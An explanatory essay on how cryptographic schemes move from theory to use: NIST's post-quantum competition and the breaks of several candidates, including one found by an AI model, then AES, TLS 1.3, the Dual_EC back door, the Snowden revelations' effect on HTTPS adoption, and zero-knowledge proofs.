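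| First product | 1980s, specialised equipment; 1989, Lotus Notes; 1994–95, Netscape's browser |
| Majority use | Not reached by early 2013, when about one-eighth of web traffic was encrypted |

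## What do standards bodies add to a published scheme?

Two companies that each built RSA from the 1978 paper alone would probably have made products that could not exchange messages, because each would have had to choose its own key length, padding and byte order. A standards body settles such choices. In cryptography, it can also organise attempts to break a scheme, and if these fail, people have some reason to trust the hardness assumption behind it.

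In 2016 NIST opened a competition to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. The first standards took almost eight years, and in that time researchers broke nearly half of the schemes NIST had accepted as candidates.

### Learning with errors

Kyber, the winning scheme for agreeing on keys, relies on learning with errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. Suppose Alice's secret is x = 12 and y = 31, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 97. She picks random coefficients, computes each total, and adds or subtracts 1 before publishing it.

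| Alice publishes | Exact total, which she keeps secret |
|---|---|
| 5x + 8y ≈ 18 | 17 |
| 9x + 20y ≈ 50 | 49 |
| 30x + 2y ≈ 33 | 34 |

Anyone could use school algebra to find x and y from the first two equations if the totals were exact. With the published totals, the same algebra gives x = 54 and y = 17, which are far from the secret values.

Bob can now send Alice one bit:

1. He adds up a random selection of her equations. The first two give 14x + 28y ≈ 68.
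2. To send a 1, he adds 48, which is about half of 97. The total becomes 116, which leaves the remainder 19. To send a 0, he adds nothing.
3. He sends Alice the numbers 14, 28 and 19.
4. Alice knows x and y, so she works out that 14x + 28y is exactly 66. She subtracts 66 from 19 and gets −47, which is the same as 50 in this arithmetic.
5. Since 50 is close to 48, the bit was a 1. For a 0 she would have got 2.

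An eavesdropper could break this toy version by trying all 9,409 possible secrets. The version of Kyber that browsers use has 768 unknowns and takes remainders after division by 3,329. The best attacks known treat the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and search for unusually short steps between its points.

Regev proved that anyone who could solve random examples of his problem could also use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems in their hardest cases. But this security reduction is asymptotic. Joel Gärtner worked out explicit sizes in 2023, and according to *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, the proof still needs far more than 10,000 unknowns. Kyber has at most 1,024, so confidence in it comes from the failure of attempts to break it.

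Regev's scheme also needed large keys, because every equation had its own list of coefficients. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev showed how to get many equations from one list by rotating it and changing some signs. Attackers might find a way to exploit that pattern, so Kyber's designers used a milder form of it in 2017. The smallest version of Kyber has an 800-byte public key, while FrodoKEM, a rival without the pattern, needs about 9,600 bytes.

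### The call and the attacks

In its December 2016 call for proposals, NIST asked for schemes at least as hard to break as AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, with a 128-bit key. NIST estimated that breaking AES at that key length would take about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. Fixing the target in advance made the candidates comparable and showed attackers what would count as a break.

NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) gives the official timeline, and NIST's report on the first round adds the number of submissions.

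| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted as complete | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round, after some mergers | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4 |
| July 2022 | Kept for a fourth round | 4 |
| March 2025 | Chosen from the fourth round | 1 |

Academics and rival teams carried out many of the attacks. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts a scheme as broken if its smallest version missed NIST's security target. By that test, 21 of the 69 schemes were broken in the first round. One attack recovered messages faster than the intended recipient could. Another 12 schemes were broken later, for a total of 33, or 48%.

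Researchers later broke ten of the 28 original submissions that NIST carried into the second round, but only two of the 20 it dropped that were unbroken at the time. The most likely explanation is that people stopped attacking the schemes NIST had dropped. If so, some of the other 18 are weak too, and nobody has found out which. Bernstein is not neutral, since he helped design several candidates and has gone to court for NIST's records, but anyone can check his list of attacks.

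### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

Two of the breaks came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a third-round finalist when Ward Beullens showed in early 2022 how to recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, advanced to the fourth round that July. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Their attack used a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not connected with the scheme.

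Rainbow and SIKE were both broken more than four years after the submission deadline. If NIST had finished four years after its call, as it roughly did with AES, both schemes would still have been in contention and apparently sound, so the long wait probably prevented mistakes.

The standards process was also slow. Kyber was available in 2017, but NIST didn't publish the standard until 2024. During those years, anyone could record traffic protected by elliptic curves and keep it until a quantum computer could decrypt it. The messaging app Signal and Google's Chrome browser began using Kyber in 2023, before the standard was published. They combined it with an elliptic-curve exchange, so that an attacker would have to break both. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in the same way in 2019, so the attack that later broke SIKE did not expose the users in that trial.

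In 2022 NIST also called for more signature schemes, because two of the three it had just chosen depended on lattices. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (May 2026) announced that nine candidates would enter the third round, including HAWK, a lattice scheme with short signatures. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), NIST had asked researchers to examine HAWK's particular hardness assumption more closely.

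Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack recovered working signing keys for two public challenge keys of HAWK-256, a deliberately small version of HAWK. It was still impractical against the full-size versions, but restoring their security margin would have meant doubling the key size, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers, whom Anthropic had told about the attack in June, withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement (Qtonic Quantum, 2026), and no product had to change.

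The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) puts the third round at about two years, so none of the remaining eight schemes is likely to become a standard before 2028, six years after the call.

### From Kyber to FIPS 203

NIST published Kyber in August 2024 as Federal Information Processing Standard 203, under the name ML-KEM. A product has to follow the standard to the byte. According to *ML-KEM Security Considerations* (Fluhrer, Dang and colleagues, 2026), it specifies three versions, with 512, 768 and 1,024 unknowns. In the 768 version, Alice's public key is 1,184 bytes, Bob's reply is 1,088 bytes, and both sides derive a 32-byte key.

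The standard also requires checks that a programmer might otherwise leave out. For example, Alice must repeat Bob's encryption to make sure he followed the rules. Without this step, honest connections would still work, but an attacker who sent her enough malformed messages could work out her private key. NIST changed some details of Kyber while standardizing it, so early adopters such as Chrome had to replace the version they had shipped.

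Programmers then need to check their code against test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. ML-KEM normally uses fresh random numbers, so each test supplies those numbers too, and correct code must reproduce the output exactly. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Regenscheid, 2026) reports that more than 20 independent laboratories test products for official validation. By March 2026, NIST's test system had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM.

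Software that produces correct outputs can still be insecure. Kyber's reference code needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time could reveal parts of the key, and most other Kyber libraries had to fix a similar flaw. The smart cards similarly leaked their keys through their power consumption. Tests that check only outputs cannot detect these leaks.

Last, standards can be written into purchasing rules. US federal agencies must use NIST's standards, so a company that wants to sell to them has to implement ML-KEM even if no other customer asks for it. By contrast, nobody could make website owners adopt HTTPS, and for years most saw no reason to pay for it. The executive order of June 2026 tightened the timetable for the most sensitive federal systems. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they must switch key agreement by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031.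 The earlier government-wide target was 2035. The order also calls for rules that would bind contractors, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*.

### AES and TLS 1.3

NIST had first run a competition of this kind for AES. The previous US standard cipher, DES, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days. DES had also attracted suspicion since the 1970s because the NSA had secretly influenced its design, so NIST held the search for a successor in public. It issued the call in September 1997, accepted 15 designs in 1998, cut them to five in 1999, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The standard followed in November 2001, just over four years after the call.

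AES has no security reduction to a simpler problem, so trust in it rests almost entirely on failed attacks. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on the 15 entries in the AES competition, that a new cipher had about a one-in-three chance of being broken within a year. Rijndael, the entry that became AES, has lasted much longer. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack that Claude improved in July 2026 works on only seven of them. In its evaluation, NIST wrongly accepted that table lookups would not leak information through timing.

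AES was faster to standardise partly because NIST chose among fewer designs for a familiar job. A cipher designer can also scramble bits in almost any way that works, whereas a public-key scheme needs enough mathematical structure for the private key to undo what the public key does. Attackers can use that structure too.

The IETF published the early versions of TLS before researchers attacked them, so browser makers and site owners had to install one fix after another between 2011 and 2016. For TLS 1.3, begun in 2014, the IETF's working group asked academics to analyse the drafts. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exist within its model. They found that a proposed extension, which let users identify themselves partway through a connection, would have let an attacker impersonate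 them. The group changed the design before anyone depended on it.

TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018, after 28 drafts. Analysis caused only part of the delay. In trials, some firewalls and other network equipment dropped connections with an unfamiliar version number, so the designers had to make the new protocol look like the old one. TLS 1.3 needs one exchange of messages before the browser can request a page, where TLS 1.2 usually needed two, and it drops the RSA key exchange that Bleichenbacher had attacked twenty years earlier. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack that the early analysis had missed. If two devices shared a key in advance and both used it to start and to accept connections, an attacker could trick one of them into connecting to itself.

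### Dual_EC, a standard with a suspected back door

Encryption keys have to be random, so a flaw in a random-number generator can break every scheme that uses it. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several generators, including Dual_EC, which came from the NSA. Dual_EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s. At each step it derives a number r from the point sP, outputs most of the digits of rQ, and uses rP to form the next s.

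Someone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can reconstruct rQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying rQ by d gives rP, and therefore the next secret number and all later output. Anyone who chose P and Q could have picked d first, and the NSA supplied both points without showing how it had chosen them.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, Dual_EC, in its standard anyway, and RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used software library. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST that month advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it dropped the generator in 2014.

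NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard. Outside experts who reviewed the affair told it to depend less on the NSA. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows d, so the back door is still only suspected. The design was dangerous whether or not the NSA knows d. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that somebody had replaced Q with a point of their own.

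Dual_EC had official approval, published parameters and validated products, but it did not have to beat rival designs, and NIST was free to ignore the one serious objection. Kyber's designers made every public key use new coefficients generated from a random seed, so that nobody could prepare them in advance, as was possible with Dual_EC's parameters.

### Margins, politics and delay

The dispute over Kyber's safety margin centres on its smallest version. The designers estimated that an attack would take 2¹⁵¹ operations, compared with NIST's target of 2¹⁴³, but said the figure could be off by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. Bernstein then published an improvement that reduces the operations needed by a factor of almost 2¹⁰, which would put the estimate slightly below the target. NIST replied that the count leaves out the work of fetching data from an enormous memory, which it thought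 added 20 to 40 bits of security. Bernstein objects that NIST counted a memory access for every operation.

Nobody can carry out 2¹⁴¹ operations, so the argument is about how much room to leave for better attacks, which have kept coming. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme with 256 unknowns would take 2¹⁵⁰ operations, but nobody believes that any more. Browsers mostly use the version with 768 unknowns, which leaves more room. In December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's recent research results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

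Bernstein's other complaint is about politics. In June 2026 an IETF group was deciding whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM in TLS without an elliptic-curve exchange alongside it. He argues that keeping the elliptic-curve layer adds almost no overhead, and that the specification's supporters were trying to win by numbers instead of answering objections. By his account, the IETF says that the process was not a vote and that the document would not be a standard. 3GPP's choice of codes for 5G also involved much coalition-building, but a poor choice there would have wasted power or chip area, while a poor choice in TLS could expose private messages.

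The complaint about delay is stronger. NIST chose the signature scheme Falcon in July 2022, and Encryption Consulting (2026) still described the Falcon standard as a draft in August 2026. HQC, the non-lattice backup for ML-KEM, was also unfinished in December 2026, 21 months after NIST selected it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). If someone found a serious flaw in lattice schemes now, agencies with a 2030 deadline would have no finished NIST standard for key agreement to switch to.

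| Milestone | Learning with errors, as used in ML-KEM | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | 2005 | 1997, NIST's call |
| Theorem proved | 2005, for sizes far larger than those in use | None; its security is an assumption |
| Efficient construction | 2010 for the structured version; 2017 for Kyber | 1998, Rijndael |
| Standard published | 2024 | 2001 |
| First product | 2023, Signal and Chrome | By 2002, Windows XP |
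| Majority use | About 2025, for people's web traffic through Cloudflare | No firm date; nearly universal on the web by the late 2010s |

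## How much did the Snowden revelations speed up encryption?

Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 are the best-known case of a demand shock, an event that suddenly raises the number of people who want a protection that already exists. TLS had been a standard for 14 years by then, but only about one-eighth of web traffic was encrypted. By early 2017, half the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. But encryption was spreading before 2013, and several projects that people credit to Snowden began before the disclosures. He may have brought that halfway point forward by a year or two, but the records are too sparse for a firm figure.

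### What the documents showed

Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The first stories, in early June, described the bulk collection of American phone records and PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data from Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies under legal orders. Later that month The Guardian reported that GCHQ was copying traffic from the fibre-optic cables entering and leaving Britain. In July the newspaper published slides about XKeyscore, the NSA's tool for searching intercepted traffic. On one slide, the agency justified its interest in unencrypted web traffic by noting that "nearly everything a typical user does on the Internet uses HTTP".

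In October the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were also copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. HTTPS protected a Gmail user's messages only as far as Google's outermost servers, after which they travelled unencrypted between data centres. An NSA sketch had a smiley face at the point where Google removed the encryption.

HTTPS protects against someone who taps a cable between a user and a website, and a company can protect its internal links by encrypting them too. Neither stops a court from ordering the company to hand over data it can read. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys.

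As Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the documents revealed very little about codebreaking. They mostly showed the NSA getting around encryption or, as with Dual_EC, undermining a standard. Snowden told Guardian readers that "encryption works". People who wanted more protection after June 2013 could therefore use mathematics from the 1970s and 1980s.

### What followed, and what had already begun

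| Date | Change | Under way before June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Google announces that it encrypts all Gmail messages between its data centres | Google approved the project in 2012 |
| May 2014 | The IETF declares mass monitoring an attack | Nothing comparable |
| August 2014 | Google's search ranking starts to favour HTTPS pages | Google had encrypted Gmail by default since 2010 |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt offers free certificates to everyone | Two teams began work in 2012 and joined forces in May 2013 |
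| April 2016 | WhatsApp completes default end-to-end encryption | The app that its protocol came from dates from 2010 |

Google provides some of the clearest evidence of a speed-up. It told the Washington Post in September 2013 that it had accelerated the data-centre project in June, and later said it had made the work a top priority after that summer's revelations. The Wikimedia Foundation announced in August 2013, after Wikipedia's logo had appeared on the XKeyscore slide, that it would speed up a move to HTTPS that it had already started. It completed the move in 2015. Both organisations had an interest in looking responsive, but both admitted that their plans predated the disclosures.

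The IETF's RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, committed designers of internet protocols to making mass monitoring harder where they can, though it encrypted nothing itself. Google's ranking signal was also weak, affecting fewer than 1% of searches at first, but it gave site owners a commercial reason to adopt HTTPS, which many had lacked.

Let's Encrypt removed the cost and most of the work of getting a certificate. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random string for the program to publish at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the string there, it takes this as evidence that the applicant controls the site and issues a certificate that lasts 90 days. The program then renews the certificate automatically. Previously, if owners forgot to renew a certificate, browsers warned visitors away from the site.

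WhatsApp had about a billion users when it completed its switch to end-to-end encryption, and none of them had to do anything. It used the protocol of Signal, a messaging app by Moxie Marlinspike's group Open Whisper Systems. Each phone stores a supply of public keys on the company's server. A sender's phone fetches one and combines it with its own keys in several Diffie–Hellman exchanges, so the two phones can agree on a secret even if the recipient's is switched off. Each message then gets a new key, which the phone computes from the previous one with a function that nobody knows how to reverse, so someone who steals today's key cannot read yesterday's messages. Each reply also brings a new Diffie–Hellman exchange, which soon prevents the thief from reading later messages.

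The basic mathematics in Signal's protocol had been ready for decades, with the key exchange dating from 1976 and elliptic-curve cryptography from 1985, but the protocol engineering that combined them was new. Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer introduced constantly changing keys for live chat in 2004, and around 2013 Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin adapted the idea for phones that are often offline. Outside researchers published the first full security analysis of the protocol in late 2016, after WhatsApp had finished deploying it.

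### HTTPS in the browser records

Firefox reports the share of pages that its users load over HTTPS, and Let's Encrypt publishes the results.

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Just under 30% |
| December 2015 | About 39% |
| January 2017 | 50% |
| December 2017 | 67% |
| December 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |
| Late 2025 | About 80% |

Google's figures for Chrome began at 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, and levelled off at 95–99% around 2020. The two browsers have different users, so comparing changes within each series is safer than comparing their levels.

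Neither series covers the years before 2013. The traffic records from that period count connections or bytes. Those counts can change when one large company changes its settings, as Facebook did in April 2013, two months before the first Snowden story.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The timing of the growth is evidence against giving Snowden most of the credit. Firefox's figure rose by about 10 percentage points in the two years before Let's Encrypt opened, and by 28 in the two years after. Growth was fastest in 2017, when Chrome also began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. Firesheep, the 2010 tool for taking over accounts on open Wi-Fi, had already pushed large sites towards encryption, and Twitter made HTTPS its default in 2012.

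Some of the later growth may still be an effect of 2013, because institutions can take years to respond to a shock. Chrome's security team proposed the warnings in December 2014, when engineers often discussed mass surveillance. The disclosures may also have helped Let's Encrypt's founders persuade the sponsors they needed. But the project itself cannot have been a reaction to Snowden, because the founders set up its parent organisation in May 2013, before the disclosures began.

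The estimated speed-up depends on how fast we assume encryption would have grown without Snowden. Suppose the encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox was 28% in January 2014 and would have risen by 4 points a year. It would have reached 50% after 5.5 years, in mid-2019, about two and a half years later than it did. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. If the ratio of encrypted to unencrypted pages had instead grown by a third each year, the share would have reached 50% after 3.3 years, in spring 2017, and the speed-up would be only a few months.

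Both assumptions fit what little we know about the earlier trend. Both calculations start in January 2014, so they miss any effect in the first six months. A fair estimate would need a consistent count of page visits for several years before June 2013, and a way to predict when free certificates and browser warnings would have arrived without the disclosures. It would also help to compare sites named in the documents with similar sites that were not.

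The disclosures may have had a clearer effect on which kind of encryption sites used. With the old RSA key exchange, anyone who obtains a site's private key can decrypt all the traffic they recorded earlier. Forward secrecy prevents this by using a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange for each connection. It became much more attractive once people knew agencies were storing traffic in bulk, and elliptic-curve exchange overtook RSA in web connections about a year later. Google had adopted forward secrecy in 2011, so this change had also started before the disclosures.

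### The warning of December 2026

A second shock began on 2 December 2026, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA issued a statement about AI companies' discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, but called on industry to upgrade quickly. In a separate release, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list everywhere they use public-key methods and to prioritize the signatures that devices check when they start up, because replacing those may mean replacing the hardware.

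The agencies did not name the affected methods. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice problems two days earlier, but it is probably unrelated. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) quotes Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a cryptographer at Cornell, as saying that running the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe". The NSA also left its lattice-based recommendations unchanged.

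Outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers that someone may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the agency still accepts 3,072-bit RSA, which suggests that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The guidance may also have a more routine explanation. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods the NSA tells operators to remove is currently approved for national security systems, and the guidance does not describe any of them as weakened.

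Many organisations already had deadlines for the change:

| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New commercial US national security systems | Must support post-quantum methods from 2027 |
| Older national security systems that cannot support them | Phased out by 2030 |
| Other US federal systems of high value or high impact | Key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| UK organisations | Most urgent upgrades from 2028 to 2031, everything by 2035 |
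| Google | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | 2029, moved to 2027 on 3 December 2026 |

The first two dates come from an NSA announcement in October 2026, and the British ones from NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, published in March 2025. The American order of June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets migration dates only for high-value and high-impact systems. It also gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule that would bind contractors by the end of 2030. Its text supports neither of two conflicting press accounts. Matishak and Martin report that it gives agencies until 2035 to finish, a goal that comes from a presidential memorandum of 2022, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that it moved the whole deadline from 2035 to 2030.

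According to Soghoian, NIST will soon bring forward the dates for retiring older methods. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move. The head of Britain's NCSC was more cautious and recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

Ordinary web traffic was well ahead of these deadlines. By late October 2025, 14 months after NIST published its standard, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, and the share was 52% that December. HTTPS took more than 17 years after the TLS standard to reach half of Firefox's page loads. The post-quantum change was quick, even without a demand shock, because browser makers, Apple and Cloudflare switched it on for everyone, so most site owners and users never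 had to decide.

The 52% covers only the connection from the browser to Cloudflare. When Cloudflare fetches a page from the website's own server, it opens a second connection, which may use older methods. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that Cloudflare measures the two connections in different units, so the measurements can't simply be combined into one figure for the whole journey. Google's unencrypted internal links left a similar gap in 2013. Upgrading key exchange also does not stop an attacker from forging a website's signature, because signatures need a separate upgrade.

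This second shock should be easier to measure than the first because many organisations had already published target dates. The day after the agencies' warning, Cloudflare (2026) brought its own target forward by two years, citing AI-accelerated research. This directly measures a change in plans, though Cloudflare sells security services and has yet to meet the new date. Deadlines were already getting shorter before December, so some of the speed-up would have happened anyway.

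| Milestone | Web encryption | End-to-end encrypted messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | 1976 | 1976 |
| Theorem proved | 1977 for RSA's correctness; 1982 for the first scheme with proven message privacy, under a hardness assumption | 2016 for Signal's protocol, under hardness assumptions |
| Efficient construction | 1976–77 | 2004 for live chat; about 2013 for phones that may be offline |
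| Standard published | 1999, TLS | 2023, the IETF's standard for group messaging |
| First product | 1994–95, Netscape's browser | 1991, PGP for email; 2011, Apple's iMessage |
| Majority use | About January 2017, by pages loaded in Firefox | 2016 among WhatsApp users; no firm date for messaging as a whole |

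## What turned zero-knowledge proofs into working infrastructure?

Theorists defined zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, but nobody had an efficient, general-purpose version until about 2013. For most of that time the necessary mathematics was missing, whereas weak demand held up web encryption for years after its methods were ready. Much of the money for turning zero-knowledge proofs into products then came from cryptocurrency, which did not exist in 1985.

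### Three properties

In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, treated a proof as a conversation, a model that AI researchers later borrowed for debates between AI systems. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks unpredictable questions. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
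- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a tiny probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

To make "learns nothing" precise, cryptographers ask whether the verifier could have written a realistic record of the conversation without the prover's help. If so, the conversation cannot have taught the verifier anything.

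Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol meets all three conditions with very little arithmetic. Suppose Alice's secret is 7. She publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Recovering 7 from 13 is a discrete-logarithm problem, the same kind of problem that Diffie and Hellman's key exchange relies on. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so Alice can replace any exponent with its remainder after division by 11.

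1. Alice picks a random number, 4, and sends Bob the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. Bob sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. Alice computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3.
4. Bob checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 8.

Suppose Alice could answer two different challenges after sending 16. Her answer to challenge 3 is 3, and her answer to challenge 5 would be 6. The challenges differ by 2 and the answers by 3, so twice her secret must leave remainder 3 when divided by 11, which means the secret is 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the secret, and a cheat who doesn't know it can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real versions have at least 2¹²⁸ challenges.

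Bob learns nothing about the 7 because he could have written such a record himself. He could pick the challenge 3 and the answer 9, then calculate that the first message must be 12 to pass the check, since 12 × 13³ and 2⁹ both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Real and invented records are equally likely to contain any given numbers, so nobody can tell them apart. This argument assumes that Bob picks his challenges at random, and designers add further steps if he might not.

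Alice must never reuse her random number, because two answers then reveal her secret. Sony made this mistake with a related signature scheme, and in 2010 hackers worked out the key that protected the PlayStation 3.

### From one secret to any statement

Schnorr's protocol proves only one kind of statement. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had already shown in 1986, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. An NP statement is one whose solution can be checked quickly, such as "this Sudoku has a solution".

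Any such statement translates into a claim that a network of points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, Alice shuffles the colours and encrypts the colour of every point separately. Bob names one line, and she decrypts its two ends. He sees two different colours but learns nothing from them, because she reshuffles the colours every round. If her colouring is faulty, there is at least one line that will expose the fault when Bob names it.

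If the network has 1,000 lines, Bob may have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching Alice cheating in each round. Reducing her chance of going undetected to one in a trillion takes about 27,600 rounds. If the network has 500 points and each encrypted colour takes 32 bytes, Alice has to send about 440 megabytes. A useful statement could need a network with millions of points.

### Removing the conversation

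Bob's ability to invent records also means that his record of a real conversation convinces nobody else. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way for Alice to produce a proof that anyone can check later. She computes the challenge herself with a hash function, which turns any data into a short, random-looking string. The challenge depends on her first message, so she can't choose the challenge first and work backwards. If she hashes a document together with that message, the proof becomes a digital signature on the document. Modern signatures of this type are 64 bytes long, and a computer can make or check one in well under a millisecond.

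David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the method is secure in the random oracle model, which assumes that the hash function returns an independent random output for each new input. A real hash function is a short, fixed program, so the proof applies to an idealised version of the method people use.

Simple proofs of identity reached products quickly. Around 1990, British satellite-television decoders used Fiat and Shamir's method to check viewers' smart cards. Proofs of more complicated statements were still far too long for practical use.

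### Making proofs short

Around 1990, complexity theorists learned to rewrite a proof so that any error spreads through most of it. A verifier can then catch an error by checking a few random entries. In 1992, Joe Kilian used these probabilistically checkable proofs to make short proofs. The prover, Alice, hashes the entries of the rewritten proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until she has a single 32-byte string. Sending this string to Bob, the verifier, commits her to every entry. When Bob asks for an entry, she sends it with the hashes that connect it to the string.

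A billion entries require 30 levels of hashes, so each check takes about 1 kilobyte and 100 checks take about 100 kilobytes. In 1994 Silvio Micali used Fiat and Shamir's method to remove the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The resulting proof was short but unusable, because writing out the long proof behind it took far too much computation. In 2012 Srinath Setty and colleagues at the University of Texas reported an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude on this approach, but the result was still practical only for some computations.

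Jens Groth started a different line of work in 2010 that led to Pinocchio, a system researchers at Microsoft and IBM built in 2013. Pinocchio turns a computation into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at most at a million points, so if the verifier compares them at one random point out of about 2²⁵⁴, a false claim will almost certainly fail.

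A prover who knew the point could choose polynomials that agree there, so somebody has to pick it, publish encrypted values that allow calculations with it, and destroy the original. Cryptographers call this a trusted setup because anyone who keeps the point can forge proofs. Groth's 2016 version, Groth16, still needs one but shrinks the proof to three elliptic curve points.

Later designs avoid the setup. Bulletproofs (2017) suit small statements, such as the claim that a hidden payment is not negative. STARKs (2018) return to Kilian's approach and use Reed–Solomon codes, which date from 1960 and are used on compact discs, to make any error show up in many places. STARKs rely only on hash functions, which quantum computers are not expected to break, but their proofs are much longer.

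| System | Proof size | Time to make | Time to check | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring proof, 1986 | 440 MB in the small example | Too slow for real statements | Too slow for real statements | No |
| Schnorr, 1989, in modern form | 64 bytes | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms | No |
| Kilian and Micali, 1992–94 | Roughly 100 KB | Hopelessly long | Short in theory | No |
| Pinocchio, 2013 | 288 bytes | Seconds to minutes | About 10 ms | Yes |
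| Zcash's first version, 2016 | 296 bytes | About 40 seconds | Under 10 ms | Yes |
| Groth16 in Zcash, 2018 | 192 bytes | A few seconds | A few ms | Yes |
| Bulletproofs, for one hidden amount | About 700 bytes | Tens of ms | A few ms | No |
| STARKs | Tens to hundreds of KB | Depends on the computation | Usually milliseconds | No |

### Private coins, rollups and age checks

A cryptocurrency keeps its payments on a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy and check. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, hides who paid whom and how much. The payer proves that they own a recorded coin, that they have not spent it before, and that the amounts balance, without revealing which coin it is. Six people, including Edward Snowden under a pseudonym, carried out the trusted setup, and forging proofs would have required all six to keep their parts of the secret rather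 than destroy them.

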